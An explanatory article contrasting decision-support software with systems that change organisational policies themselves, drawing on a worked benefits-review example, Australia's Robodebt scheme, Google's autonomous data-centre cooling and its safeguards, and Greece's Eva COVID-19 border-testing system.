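# AI systems that change an organisation's policies themselves, and how they differ from decision-support software

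## Software that advises, software that decides and software that changes the rule

A policy is a standing rule that an organisation applies to large numbers of cases. For example, a shop has a price list, a bank has credit limits, a tax office inspects a set share of returns, and a benefits office opens a review when a claim looks doubtful enough. People normally set policies and revise them from time to time. When they revise them, they consult administrative data, meaning the claims, payments, forms, sales, test results and case notes that an organisation keeps as it works.

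Computers have helped with that revision for about half a century. A decision-support system analyses data and presents options or advice to a person, who makes the decision and carries it out. Some newer systems also make the change themselves. They read the records, work out that a price, threshold, allocation or limit should change, and change it. This is a policy adjustment, which differs from deciding one case under the existing policy. Engineers have given software this power over data-centre cooling, a lender has done so for risk settings, and several governments have plans to do the same. How large a step this is depends on what software did before. The usual account, in which computers advised and people decided, is only partly right.

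### A person at the terminal

The idea of decision support grew out of disappointment with early business computing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that after fifteen years of computers in industry, firms had automated payrolls, order entry and status reports, but very few of their systems had much effect on management. They blamed the lack of a framework for distinguishing kinds of decision, and built one from two earlier classifications.

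Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations, divided problem solving into intelligence (searching for conditions that call for a decision), design (inventing and analysing possible courses of action) and choice (selecting one of them). Gorry and Morton call a problem structured if someone can write down a procedure for all three phases. Simple stock control is structured. When the stock falls below a re-order point, a formula gives the quantity to buy and the computer selects it automatically. In a semi-structured problem, one or two of the phases have no such procedure. For example, it may be hard to notice a problem but easy to work out the remedy. In that case, Gorry and Morton would have the manager and the computer look for problems together and leave the other phases to the computer.

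Robert Anthony's 1965 book on planning and control supplied the other classification, which sorts managerial work by purpose. In strategic planning, a few senior people set the organisation's objectives and the policies that govern its resources, at irregular intervals. Management control ensures that the organisation uses its resources well within those policies. Operational control ensures that specific tasks get done, and leaves much less room for judgement. A change of policy belongs near the top of this scheme, but nearly all computers in 1971 were used for operational control, at the bottom.

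Gorry and Morton wanted to bring computers into the semi-structured and unstructured work that took up most of a senior manager's attention. They wrote of "management decision systems"; the name "decision support system" became common later. Sprague (1980), in *A Framework for the Development of Decision Support Systems*, described the technology, how to develop such a system, and the people who build and use it. His companion paper in Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems*, the proceedings of a June 1980 meeting, lists the parts. The data base must draw on outside sources as well as the organisation's own transactions. The model base holds the calculations that turn data into forecasts or comparisons. The interface lets the user see results and try alternatives. The last part is the user, who has a task to do and makes the decision. Watson (2018), in *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework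 for Developing Decision Support Systems*, judges that the core of this framework remains valid for business intelligence and the analysis of very large data sets.

Sprague's best example comes from Santa Clara County in California, which experimented with a system for drawing police beats. A master sergeant displayed a map outline with the calls for service and activity levels in each zone, then tried different ways to divide the territory. A later experiment used a linear programming model, which calculates the best answer under stated constraints, to solve the same problem, but the result was less satisfactory than the sergeant's. Sprague mentions this only in passing and gives no measure of satisfaction, so it proves little about whether people generally do better than formulas. The example does illustrate the kind of system Sprague wanted, which imposed no decision process on its user.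 He also observed that the user was largely free to ignore the system.

He also complained that definitions of decision-support software were either too strict or too loose. The strict one (an interactive system that helps people use data and models on unstructured problems) excluded most existing systems, and the loose one included almost any software that contributed to a decision. To distinguish advice from action, the most important part of his description is the person who decides, because data, models and screens are found in every kind of system.

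### Decisions that computers already made

The founding texts themselves show that software did more than advise. Reordering stock, Gorry and Morton write, used to be the work of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did it, and for standard items it did better on average than most people. The formula is the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of keeping stock. With yearly demand D, a cost K for placing each order and a cost h for holding one unit for a year, the cheapest quantity to order at a time is

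Q = √(2DK / h)

A hypothetical firm that sells 1,200 units a year and pays $50 to place an order and $3 a year to store a unit should order √(2 × 1,200 × 50 / 3) = 200 units at a time. Once the firm trusts the formula, nobody needs to review each order. Gorry and Morton expected managers to keep handing such decisions to machines as analysts came to understand them. They did not expect managers to run out of work, since ten more problems were waiting for every one solved.

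The same shift happened in public administration. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) give the benefits platforms of three American states as examples: Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN. Programmers wrote the eligibility rules into these systems by hand, and caseworkers often reviewed only a sample of the output before it became final. Errors typically came from incorrectly coded rules. Such systems make automated decisions, which means that the software decides individual cases and puts those decisions into effect under rules that people have fixed.

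Stock control offers a modest precedent for software that changes a rule. Suppose the firm lets its stock program update the demand estimate from sales records, and the estimate rises from 1,200 units to 1,875. The program then raises the order quantity from 200 to 250 without a manager's involvement. Because the order quantity is a standing rule, the program has adjusted a policy. Nobody minded this because, as Gorry and Morton remark, stock control leaves little doubt about the goal or how to judge a solution. The people who suffer from a bad answer are also mostly the people who chose the formula. Neither condition holds for a rule about who gets a loan or whose benefit claim is reviewed.

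### One threshold, three powers

An invented example shows how these powers differ. A benefits office receives several thousand claims a week. A statistical model gives each claim a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher when similar past claims contained errors more often. The office reviews any claim that scores above 0.30. That is 500 claims in an ordinary week, and the staff could review 600.

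In version A, a dashboard shows a manager that a threshold of 0.27 would fill the reviewers' time. She may agree, or she may leave the threshold alone because she knows that seasonal workers cluster around 0.28 due to their irregular earnings, and that reviewers found nothing when they checked them last year. The software advises and the manager has the formal right to decide, but in practice she may always follow the dashboard's figure.

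Version B compares each score with the threshold of 0.30 and sends the 500 review notices itself, without a member of staff opening the files. The software has the power to decide cases, but only an official can change the office's rule.

In version C, the office tells the software to keep the reviewers fully occupied, and the software resets the threshold every Monday. It ranks the week's claims by score, counts down from the top to the number the reviewers can handle, and puts the threshold just below the last claim counted. If N(t) is the number of claims that week that score above t, and K is the number of reviews the staff can do, the software picks the smallest t for which N(t) is no greater than K. Here is an invented example covering four weeks.

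| Week | Reviews the staff can do | Claims above 0.30 | Threshold the software sets | Claimant who scores 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 0.27 | Review |
| 2 (reviewers on leave) | 450 | 500 | 0.32 | No review |
| 3 (a rush of claims) | 600 | 620 | 0.31 | No review |
| 4 | 600 | 465 | 0.26 | Review |

The three versions use the same data and model, so an audit of the risk score would give the same result for each. The claimant with a score of 0.28 receives a review notice in week 1. In week 2 she would not have received one, because some reviewers were on holiday, although she had done nothing different. An official chose the objective (the quantity or goal the system has to improve), and a programmer wrote the counting procedure. Together with the staff rota, these determined how people with a score of 0.28 were treated, without any official deciding it.

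Version C also follows a fixed rule that people chose, which is to review the 600 highest scores, or however many the staff can manage. Every system that adjusts a policy has a similar fixed goal or procedure above the setting it changes. But the setting directly affects claimants and officials. An official using version B can tell someone in March what score will lead to a review in April, but under version C nobody can, because the answer depends on other people's claims and on how many reviewers are on holiday. The comparison with a fixed rule also gets weaker as the procedure gets more complicated. An auditor with the logs can recompute every threshold in the table above, but might have no way to do so if a learned model or a language model picked the numbers.

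The word "policy" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. There, a policy is a function that maps each situation the program observes to an action. A researcher in that field would call version C's procedure for picking the threshold a policy, and the choice of 0.27 an action. So a program can change the office's policy every Monday while its own policy, in the researcher's sense, stays the same all year.

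### Robodebt, a fixed rule at scale

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt is a real and much worse counterpart to version B. The Department of Human Services devised it to recover overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator. The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several official names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible for it. Where a recipient's reported income differed from the tax office's figure and nobody had explained the difference, the department calculated some debts by averaging income.

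Self-Employed Australia reproduces an extract from the inquiry's description of the rule. If the recipient did not respond, did not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the tax data, the system divided the amount the employer had declared evenly over the fortnights in the period, often the employment period the employer had indicated. In any fortnight where the averaged amount was more than the recipient could earn before the benefit started to fall, the system assumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

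Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer has declared A$13,000. If the period on record is the whole year, the system divides A$13,000 by 26 and gets A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (Australia's real rules were more complicated), the system finds an overpayment of A$200 in each benefit fortnight and a total debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

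In this case, averaging understates her income by A$500 in each working fortnight and overstates it by A$500 in each fortnight on benefit. The errors cancel out over the year, but she received benefit only in the second half, so the debt reflects only the overstatements. Averaging is accurate when earnings are steady all year, but people who receive unemployment or student payments typically do not have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and adds that for students the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He had warned about the practice in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time that the department could not possibly have done it.

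Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion as the amount "recovered", but this looks like the amount demanded. In July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's central finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World.

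None of this required software that learns or changes its own rule. People chose to average incomes, and the software applied their choice to several hundred thousand cases. Version B can therefore be dangerous too, not only version C. The advantage of the fixed rule was that an outside expert could work out what was wrong with it, and the inquiry could describe it in a paragraph. If the method of calculation had changed from week to week, each recipient would have had to find out which method applied to her.

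Automated decisions under a fixed rule remain common in Australia, and involving staff does not in itself make them decision support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool for aged care that became mandatory in November 2025. Human assessors visit and collect the data, and the tool then classifies how much funding the person may receive. It gave some people a lower classification after their health had got worse, and the assessors could not override it. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessor's professional judgement, which was still before the lower house when iTnews reported in mid-2026. The sergeant in Santa Clara, by contrast, could discard any beat on the screen. The legal tests for automated decisions depend partly on how much power the person involved has.

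### What "agentic" adds

The newest AI systems are often described as agentic. Rystrøm and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work, apply the word to systems that pursue broad, complicated goals with some independence and change things in the world around them. They place agentic systems last on a scale of five classes. Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Glass-box systems derive their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them, as with the logistic regression that scores families for risk of child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Black-box systems are hard to inspect in this way. General-purpose systems, including large language models, start from broad training that someone else has usually carried out. Agentic systems are mostly general-purpose models with tools attached, but Rystrøm and colleagues also include autonomous vehicles,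 many of which do not rest on a general-purpose model, so the boundary of the class is loose.

The paper reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support. The term "agentic" can encourage the same overgeneralisation, so it helps to define an agentic system plainly, as software that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one, whether or not it uses a language model.

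On that definition version C is agentic, since it pursues full occupancy week after week without anyone approving the threshold. Yet its resetting procedure is a few lines that sort and count, which the five-class scale counts as hand-coded. Estonia's Bürokratt, by contrast, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that fetches information from state databases to answer citizens' queries. Rystrøm and colleagues present it as an early vision of an agentic system, but fetching information for a citizen changes no policy. Being agentic is therefore separate from being able to change an organisation's rules, and it is necessary to know whether a system can change the rules to know how many people a single action can reach.

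Systems that adjust policy all run a loop of five steps: observe, estimate, choose, execute and evaluate. In version C, the software observes the week's scores and the staff rota, estimates how many reviews each possible threshold would produce, chooses one, and executes the choice by writing 0.27 into the setting that the notice program reads. At the end of the week, it evaluates the result by comparing the hours the reviewers worked with the hours they had. Simon's intelligence, design and choice correspond roughly to observing, estimating and choosing, and Sprague's paper already showed implementation as a separate step. With decision support, a person chooses and executes. In an automated decision under a fixed rule, software processes the cases while people evaluate and revise the rule, whereas a policy-adjusting system does all five steps itself.

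Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw similar lines, using terms they describe as their own rather than established. They distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describe a loop in which data feeds a model, the model feeds an agent, and the agent's action produces new data. Evaluation can go wrong at that last step. In version C, the office learns whether a claim contained an error only if a reviewer looks at it, so when the threshold rises to 0.32, the office no longer learns whether claims between 0.27 and 0.32 contained errors. Because the objective is occupancy, a week in which 600 reviews find no errors still counts as a success.

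Engineers worked on such loops well before language models. Between 2001 and 2003 IBM promoted a design called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. IBM worried that computer installations were becoming too complicated for administrators to tune by hand. Administrators would state goals, and the software would monitor the machines, analyse the readings, plan a change and execute it. The software adjusted technical settings, such as the share of memory or processing power that each task received. Software that adjusts credit limits or review thresholds needs little more engineering, but its changes affect people outside the organisation.

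### Four questions for any such system

Four questions are more useful than a label for understanding a system of this kind: who sets the goal, what the software may change, how it reasons from the data, and who can stop it or reverse its changes.

People usually choose the goal that the software pursues. In version C, the office chose to keep its reviewers fully occupied, perhaps because idle reviewers look bad in a budget. It could have chosen errors found per review or money recovered, and either goal would have produced a different threshold from the same scores. Ministers and officials set Robodebt's goal, which was to recover overpayments. Asking about the goal therefore means asking who chose it and whether that person saw what it would imply for someone with a score of 0.28.

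Operating bounds are limits, enforced by something outside the software's reasoning part, on which settings it can change, by how much and how often. Version C as described has none. The office could keep the threshold between 0.25 and 0.35 and let it move by no more than 0.01 a week, with a separate program to reject any value that breaks these limits. In the four weeks of the table, these limits would have left some reviewers idle in some weeks and built up a backlog in others. Some offices would accept this to give claimants more predictability.

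The software may process the data by sorting and counting, as here, by making a statistical estimate, or by using a language model to read case notes. The method affects which mistakes to expect and whether anyone can find them afterwards. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that for systems that act over time, checking individual outputs after the fact is no longer enough, and someone has to monitor the running system. Version C supports their argument even though it has no language model. Every notice it sends is correct under that week's threshold, so an inspector who checked notices one by one would find no fault.

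An official who can switch the software off may still have trouble reversing what it has already done. Rollback, which restores the earlier setting, would return the threshold to 0.30 within minutes, but it would not recall the notices sent at 0.27 or release any payments the office held up in the meantime. The Australian government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. In September 2026 it was preparing legislation to exempt from tax the compensation due to about 125,000 of the people affected, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

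## Google's data-centre cooling, first as advice and then as direct control

Google has used two related systems to cool its data centres. The first, from 2016, recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. The second, which Google described in 2018, applied the settings itself. Both had much the same goal and machinery, so the case is close to a comparison of advice and direct control within one organisation.

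Servers turn electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry the heat out of the building. Each machine has a setpoint, a target such as a water temperature, that a local controller maintains. A setpoint resembles a policy because it is a standing instruction, though it applies to machines rather than people's cases. Good setpoints are hard to find because the machines affect one another. If the cooling towers use more power to produce colder water, the chillers need less power, and the best balance depends on the weather and the amount of heat to remove.

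### Recommendations that operators carried out

Google's advisory and control systems built on a model that only made predictions. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao (2014) trained a neural network (a program that learns numerical relationships from examples) on operating data from Google's data centres to predict power usage effectiveness, or PUE. PUE is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.10 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overhead add 10% to the energy used for computing. The model's average error was about 0.4% at a PUE of 1.10.

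DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then worked with the data-centre team to turn predictions into advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted future PUE. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant outside its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

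The team tested the system on one live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. PUE fell when they were on and rose again when they were off, on what Evans and Gao call a typical day of testing. They report a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling and a 15% cut in the PUE overhead. In a data centre that used 100 units of energy for computing and 12 for everything else (the overhead), cooling would have to account for 4.5 of the 12 units for both percentages to hold. The system would then save 1.8 units, cutting the building's total consumption from 112 to 110.2, or by 1.6%. That is far less than the 40% headline figure, but still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size.

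### Why Google removed the manual step

The data-centre operators prompted the move from advice to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

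The 2018 system repeats the following cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfies its safety constraints.
4. It sends the settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against constraints of its own.
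5. The local system puts them into effect, and later snapshots record what happened.

That makes 288 cycles a day. Anyone who had to approve each one would have little time for other work, and would probably soon start approving them without much thought.

When the system only gave advice, an operator could reject a recommendation for a reason nobody had written down. Once the system controlled the cooling directly, that knowledge affected the settings only if someone had already turned it into a constraint, or if an operator noticed a problem and stepped in.

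### The safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. In one, the software estimates how confident it is in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. In another, called two-layer verification, the cloud software checks its chosen settings against the operators' constraints, and the local control system then checks them again. The second check is separate from the software that chooses the settings, so it would block a setting that broke a local limit even if the neural networks had badly misjudged the effects. Neither check would catch a setting that was within every limit but wasteful.

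The other mechanisms are for when something goes wrong. The system monitors itself for violations. If it finds one, it switches automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. Operators can override any action or leave AI control altogether, which returns the plant to its ordinary on-site rules. The fallback does not need anyone to run the plant by hand, but it does need an operator who can recognise bad control, and Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises concerns about how AI tools will affect staff as the tools take over more operational decisions.

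Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much more energy could have been saved. Limiting how fast settings can change may reduce savings only slightly. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, simulated the water cooling of Frontier, an American supercomputer. The best settings saved 30.1% of the energy with no limit on how fast pumps and temperatures could change, and 27.8% with one. Frontier's plant differs from Google's, and nobody has tried these settings on the real machine, so the result is only suggestive.

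### Forty per cent and thirty per cent

Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at its launch and by about 30% after nine months. The 30% cannot be compared with the 40% from 2016 to judge whether the system did better with people in charge, because the two figures measure different things. The 40% is a cut in cooling energy at one site, compared with periods when the recommendations were off, and Evans and Gao describe it as "up to" 40%. The 30% is an average over several data centres and refers to the energy needed for each unit of cooling, compared with a historical baseline from before AI control. Gamble and Gao do not say whether that baseline includes months when operators were already following the software's advice. If it does, the 30% came on top of some of the earlier savings. The narrower range of settings would also have held down the 30% figure.

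Both figures come from the company's own blog posts. The trade publication Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished, and Jadhav and Liu recall that the 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Google's researchers did publish a paper on a separate system, which regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor after only a few hours of exploration (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*). Jadhav and Liu put the resulting cost reduction at 17.9% and consider it rigorously documented.

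### Live trials in two other buildings

The most informative tests took place outside Google's data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests run with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, on a university's chiller plant and on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but these buildings were harder to control because demand varied with the number of people inside and the software had to coordinate several chillers.

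The software and the existing rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the software, the plant at the university used 9% less energy and the one at the complex used 13% less, and the comfort limits were met about as often as under the existing controller. That controller had just been tuned, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the software saved less in hot weather when the machines were close to capacity.

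Savings grew over time here too. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather may have been responsible. Gamble and Gao credited Google's rise in savings from 12% to 30% to more data alone, although the seasons also changed over those nine months, and one of Google's operators praised the system for taking advantage of winter conditions. The trials also had no days on which people carried out the software's advice. They therefore show that direct control can beat fixed rules, but not how much difference removing the person makes. Google's figures don't show this either.

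The paper explains how the software chooses. Ten neural networks, each with different random starting values, predict the effects of up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Where the ten disagree, the software treats the prediction as uncertain. Write E for the average prediction of energy use, C for the average prediction of a quantity with an upper limit L, and s for the spread among the ten networks. The software keeps a combination only if

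C + s(C) ≤ L

and normally picks the survivor with the lowest E + s(E). In this invented example, the chilled water must not be warmer than 45°F:

| Combination | Power, average + spread (kW) | Water temperature, average + spread (°F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 + 40 = 440 | 44.0 + 0.5 = 44.5 | Allowed |
| B | 420 + 10 = 430 | 44.2 + 0.4 = 44.6 | Chosen |
| C | 380 + 5 = 385 | 44.6 + 0.7 = 45.3 | Discarded |

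A has a lower average than B, but the networks' predictions for it vary more. In 5% of cycles, the software instead favours promising combinations whose effects are uncertain, to learn about them. A would then score 400 − 40 = 360 against 410 for B and would probably get a trial, while C would still be excluded.

The software needed these experiments because it could learn little from the old records. The rule-based controller had used many of the same settings day after day, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings. Such a network is useless for deciding which settings to change. Luo and colleagues detected the fault by using the model to predict the effect of changes, such as running one chiller instead of two, and comparing the predictions with what engineers knew. They fixed it partly by choosing the network's inputs more carefully,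 and partly by training only on data from the days when the software was in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

The limits were also difficult to specify. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable, but had never had to write down every such situation in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, which the engineers noticed when it produced no settings. Sometimes they ruled out settings that the old controller had used, which the engineers found by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The engineers worked with Trane to resolve the conflicts and relax the limits that were too strict. Google's operators presumably faced some of the same work when they stopped vetting each recommendation.

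In both buildings the old rules were the default. The software took over only after the operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if the software broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also end AI control manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the software could resume.

### Caution among other operators

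Eight years after Google's announcement, most data-centre operators are unwilling to go as far. *Most corporate IT is off premises* (Dubie, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres. In it, 31% said they trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes. The 2025 figures in IEEE Spectrum were similar, at one in three and 14%. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found more trust in lower-risk uses, such as analysing sensor data and predicting when machines will need maintenance. Suppliers are more enthusiastic. Of those in the Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% already offer AI features, and cooling is among the leading uses.

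Operators have some reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of control methods, mostly from their abstracts. It found that 18 had tested the method only in simulation and 5 had tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. Jadhav and Liu cite a 2025 study that reported savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

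### Why cooling was comparatively easy to delegate

Meters record energy use, and hardly anyone objects to using less energy for the same cooling. But the objective left out water use. Donnellan and colleagues point out that PUE does not cover the trade-off between power and water, and Ullah and colleagues found that none of the 28 control studies accounted for water use. Cooling towers evaporate water, so software that runs them harder to save electricity may use more water without affecting its score.

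Feedback was also fast. Most settings in the trials with Trane showed their effects within 5 to 15 minutes. Where effects took longer, the engineers did not let the learning software decide. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so hand-written rules decided how many chillers ran. The order in which chillers took turns could change only every few weeks, and the engineers left it out of the trial.

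Most mistakes were reversible. If a setpoint wasted energy, the software could choose another five minutes later, so little electricity was lost. Overheating the servers would have been more serious, so temperature was a constraint the software had to meet even if that used more energy.

Finally, the software did not decide anyone's rights. Its changes could have made people in the flats and the clinic uncomfortable, but the building managers had set limits to prevent that. Nobody was entitled to a particular water temperature, so the operators did not have to give notice of a change, explain it or hear an appeal.

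## Greece's border testing system, which moved tests as results came in

In the summer of 2020, Greece let software decide which arriving travellers had to take a COVID-19 test. The system, nicknamed Eva, ran from 6 August to 1 November at about 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Each night it used the results of earlier travellers to set how many people from each group to test at each entry point. A group's chance of being tested was therefore a rule that lasted one day, much like the weekly review threshold in version C of the benefits example.

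Greece reopened its borders on 1 July because it could not afford to keep them closed, as Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, explains in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). Most European governments sorted countries into lists. Travellers from a white-listed country entered freely, those from a grey-listed country needed a negative test before they left, and those from a red-listed country had to quarantine. Governments based the lists on published figures for cases, deaths and positive tests, but interpreted them differently. On 1 July, for example, Spain's white list included countries that were on Croatia's grey or red list.

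Greece had planned to test arrivals at random. A few months into the pandemic, the operations researcher Kimon Drakopoulos emailed the prime minister and the head of the national COVID-19 task force, according to a *Nature* editorial that Protothema (2021) republished. He, Bastani and their colleague Vishal Gupta later designed Eva with the government.

### The goal and its limits

Greece could not test everyone. Health officials relied on PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material in a laboratory. New testing machines would have taken three to six months to obtain, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. In August and September, the country carried out about 5,400 tests a day.

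Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, state the problem formally. Let x stand for the details recorded about a traveller, e for an entry point and t for a day. R(x,t) is the unknown probability that a traveller with details x is infected on day t, and T(x,e,t) is the number of tests that such travellers receive at entry point e. The software chooses the values of T to

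maximise E[ Σₜ Σₓ Σₑ T(x,e,t) × R(x,t) ]

subject to two constraints:

Σₓ T(x,e,t) ≤ B(e,t) for every entry point and day

T(x,e,t) ≤ A(x,e,t) for every kind of traveller, entry point and day

The aim is to find as many infected travellers as possible over the whole season. B is the maximum number of tests the entry point can use that day. A is the number of travellers of a given kind who arrive, which limits how many of that kind can be tested.

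Nobody knew the infection rate among travellers from each country, and the rates changed during the summer. If they had been known, deciding whom to test would have been easy. Suppose an airport has 100 tests and expects 300 travellers, 60 from a country where 1% are infected and 240 from one where 0.2% are. The best plan is to test all 60 from the first country and 40 from the second. This finds 0.68 cases on average, compared with 0.36 for random testing.

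The objective gives every infected traveller the same weight. Someone going to a crowded resort counts as much as someone going to an isolated house, although the first would probably infect more people.

### From the passenger form to the test result

Each household filled in a passenger locator form at least 24 hours before arrival. The form recorded the household's country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person completing it, the place and date of arrival, and the destination in Greece. Some remote entry points had unreliable internet connections, so Eva had to choose the whole day's tests in advance. Eva started at midnight, and the travel system had five minutes to send every household a QR code.

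*Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, a separate study of a Greek island, describes how border staff used the code to direct travellers either to a screening area or into the country. Laboratories saved capacity by testing samples in groups of five. Results took 24 to 48 hours, and tested travellers isolated at their destination while they waited. Those who tested positive then went into quarantine.

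Eva used the results to update its estimates in two steps. It first sorted travellers into types. The form allowed for ten age groups, three gender options and about 17,000 regions, which made more than 500,000 combinations, far too many to estimate separately from a few thousand tests a day. Eva therefore started with one type per country, about 170 in all. Once a week, it applied LASSO regression, a statistical method that sets the weight of most factors to zero and keeps only those that clearly help to predict the result. If travellers from Madrid tested positive noticeably more often than travellers from Spain as a whole, Eva replaced the type "Spain" with "Madrid" and "Spain except Madrid".

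Over the summer, this procedure split off only a handful of regions and never created a type based on age or gender. Age may still have been relevant to infection. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the form was the likely reason no such type appeared, since one person's age and gender stood for a whole household.

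The second step estimated the prevalence of each type, meaning the share of its travellers who were infected. Eva discarded results older than 14 days because the epidemic moved quickly. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so dividing the number of positive tests by the number of tests gave worse estimates on average than guessing zero for every country.

Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls estimates that rest on few tests towards the average for similar types. Write p for the share of positive tests in a type, n for the number of tests, m for the average across similar types and S for the strength of the pull. The estimate is

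S/(S + n) × m + n/(S + n) × p

Eva calculated m and S from the test data, separately for white-, grey- and black-listed countries. In an invented example with m = 0.2% and S = 300, a type with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but the formula gives an estimate of 0.46%, because one positive in 50 tests could easily be chance. A type with 60 positives in 3,000 tests has the same raw rate but gets an estimate of 1.84%.

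The designers chose this empirical Bayes formula over gradient boosting, a more complicated machine-learning method that often predicts better, because officials had to be able to understand the estimates. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 67,154 real records, then added one invented positive case from one country and trained it again. The changes in individual countries' estimates ranged from a fall of 81% to a rise of 504%. The country whose estimate fell by 81% had no apparent connection with the extra case, and its earlier estimate of more than 3% was high enough for officials to discuss restrictions. In the empirical Bayes formula, an extra case raises the estimate for its own type and has little effect on the others.

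### Why some tests went to groups that looked safe

If Eva had given every test to the types with the highest estimated prevalence, within two weeks it would have had no recent results for the other types. With n = 0 for those types, the formula would have returned the average m, however bad an outbreak had become. Version C of the benefits example has the same problem with claims that nobody reviews.

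A bandit algorithm is designed for this problem. It repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, balancing the option that has worked best so far (exploitation) against trying others (exploration). The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best must spend some coins to find out. In Eva, the machines were types of traveller and a payout was a positive test. The odds of a positive test changed from week to week, so Eva had to keep exploring.

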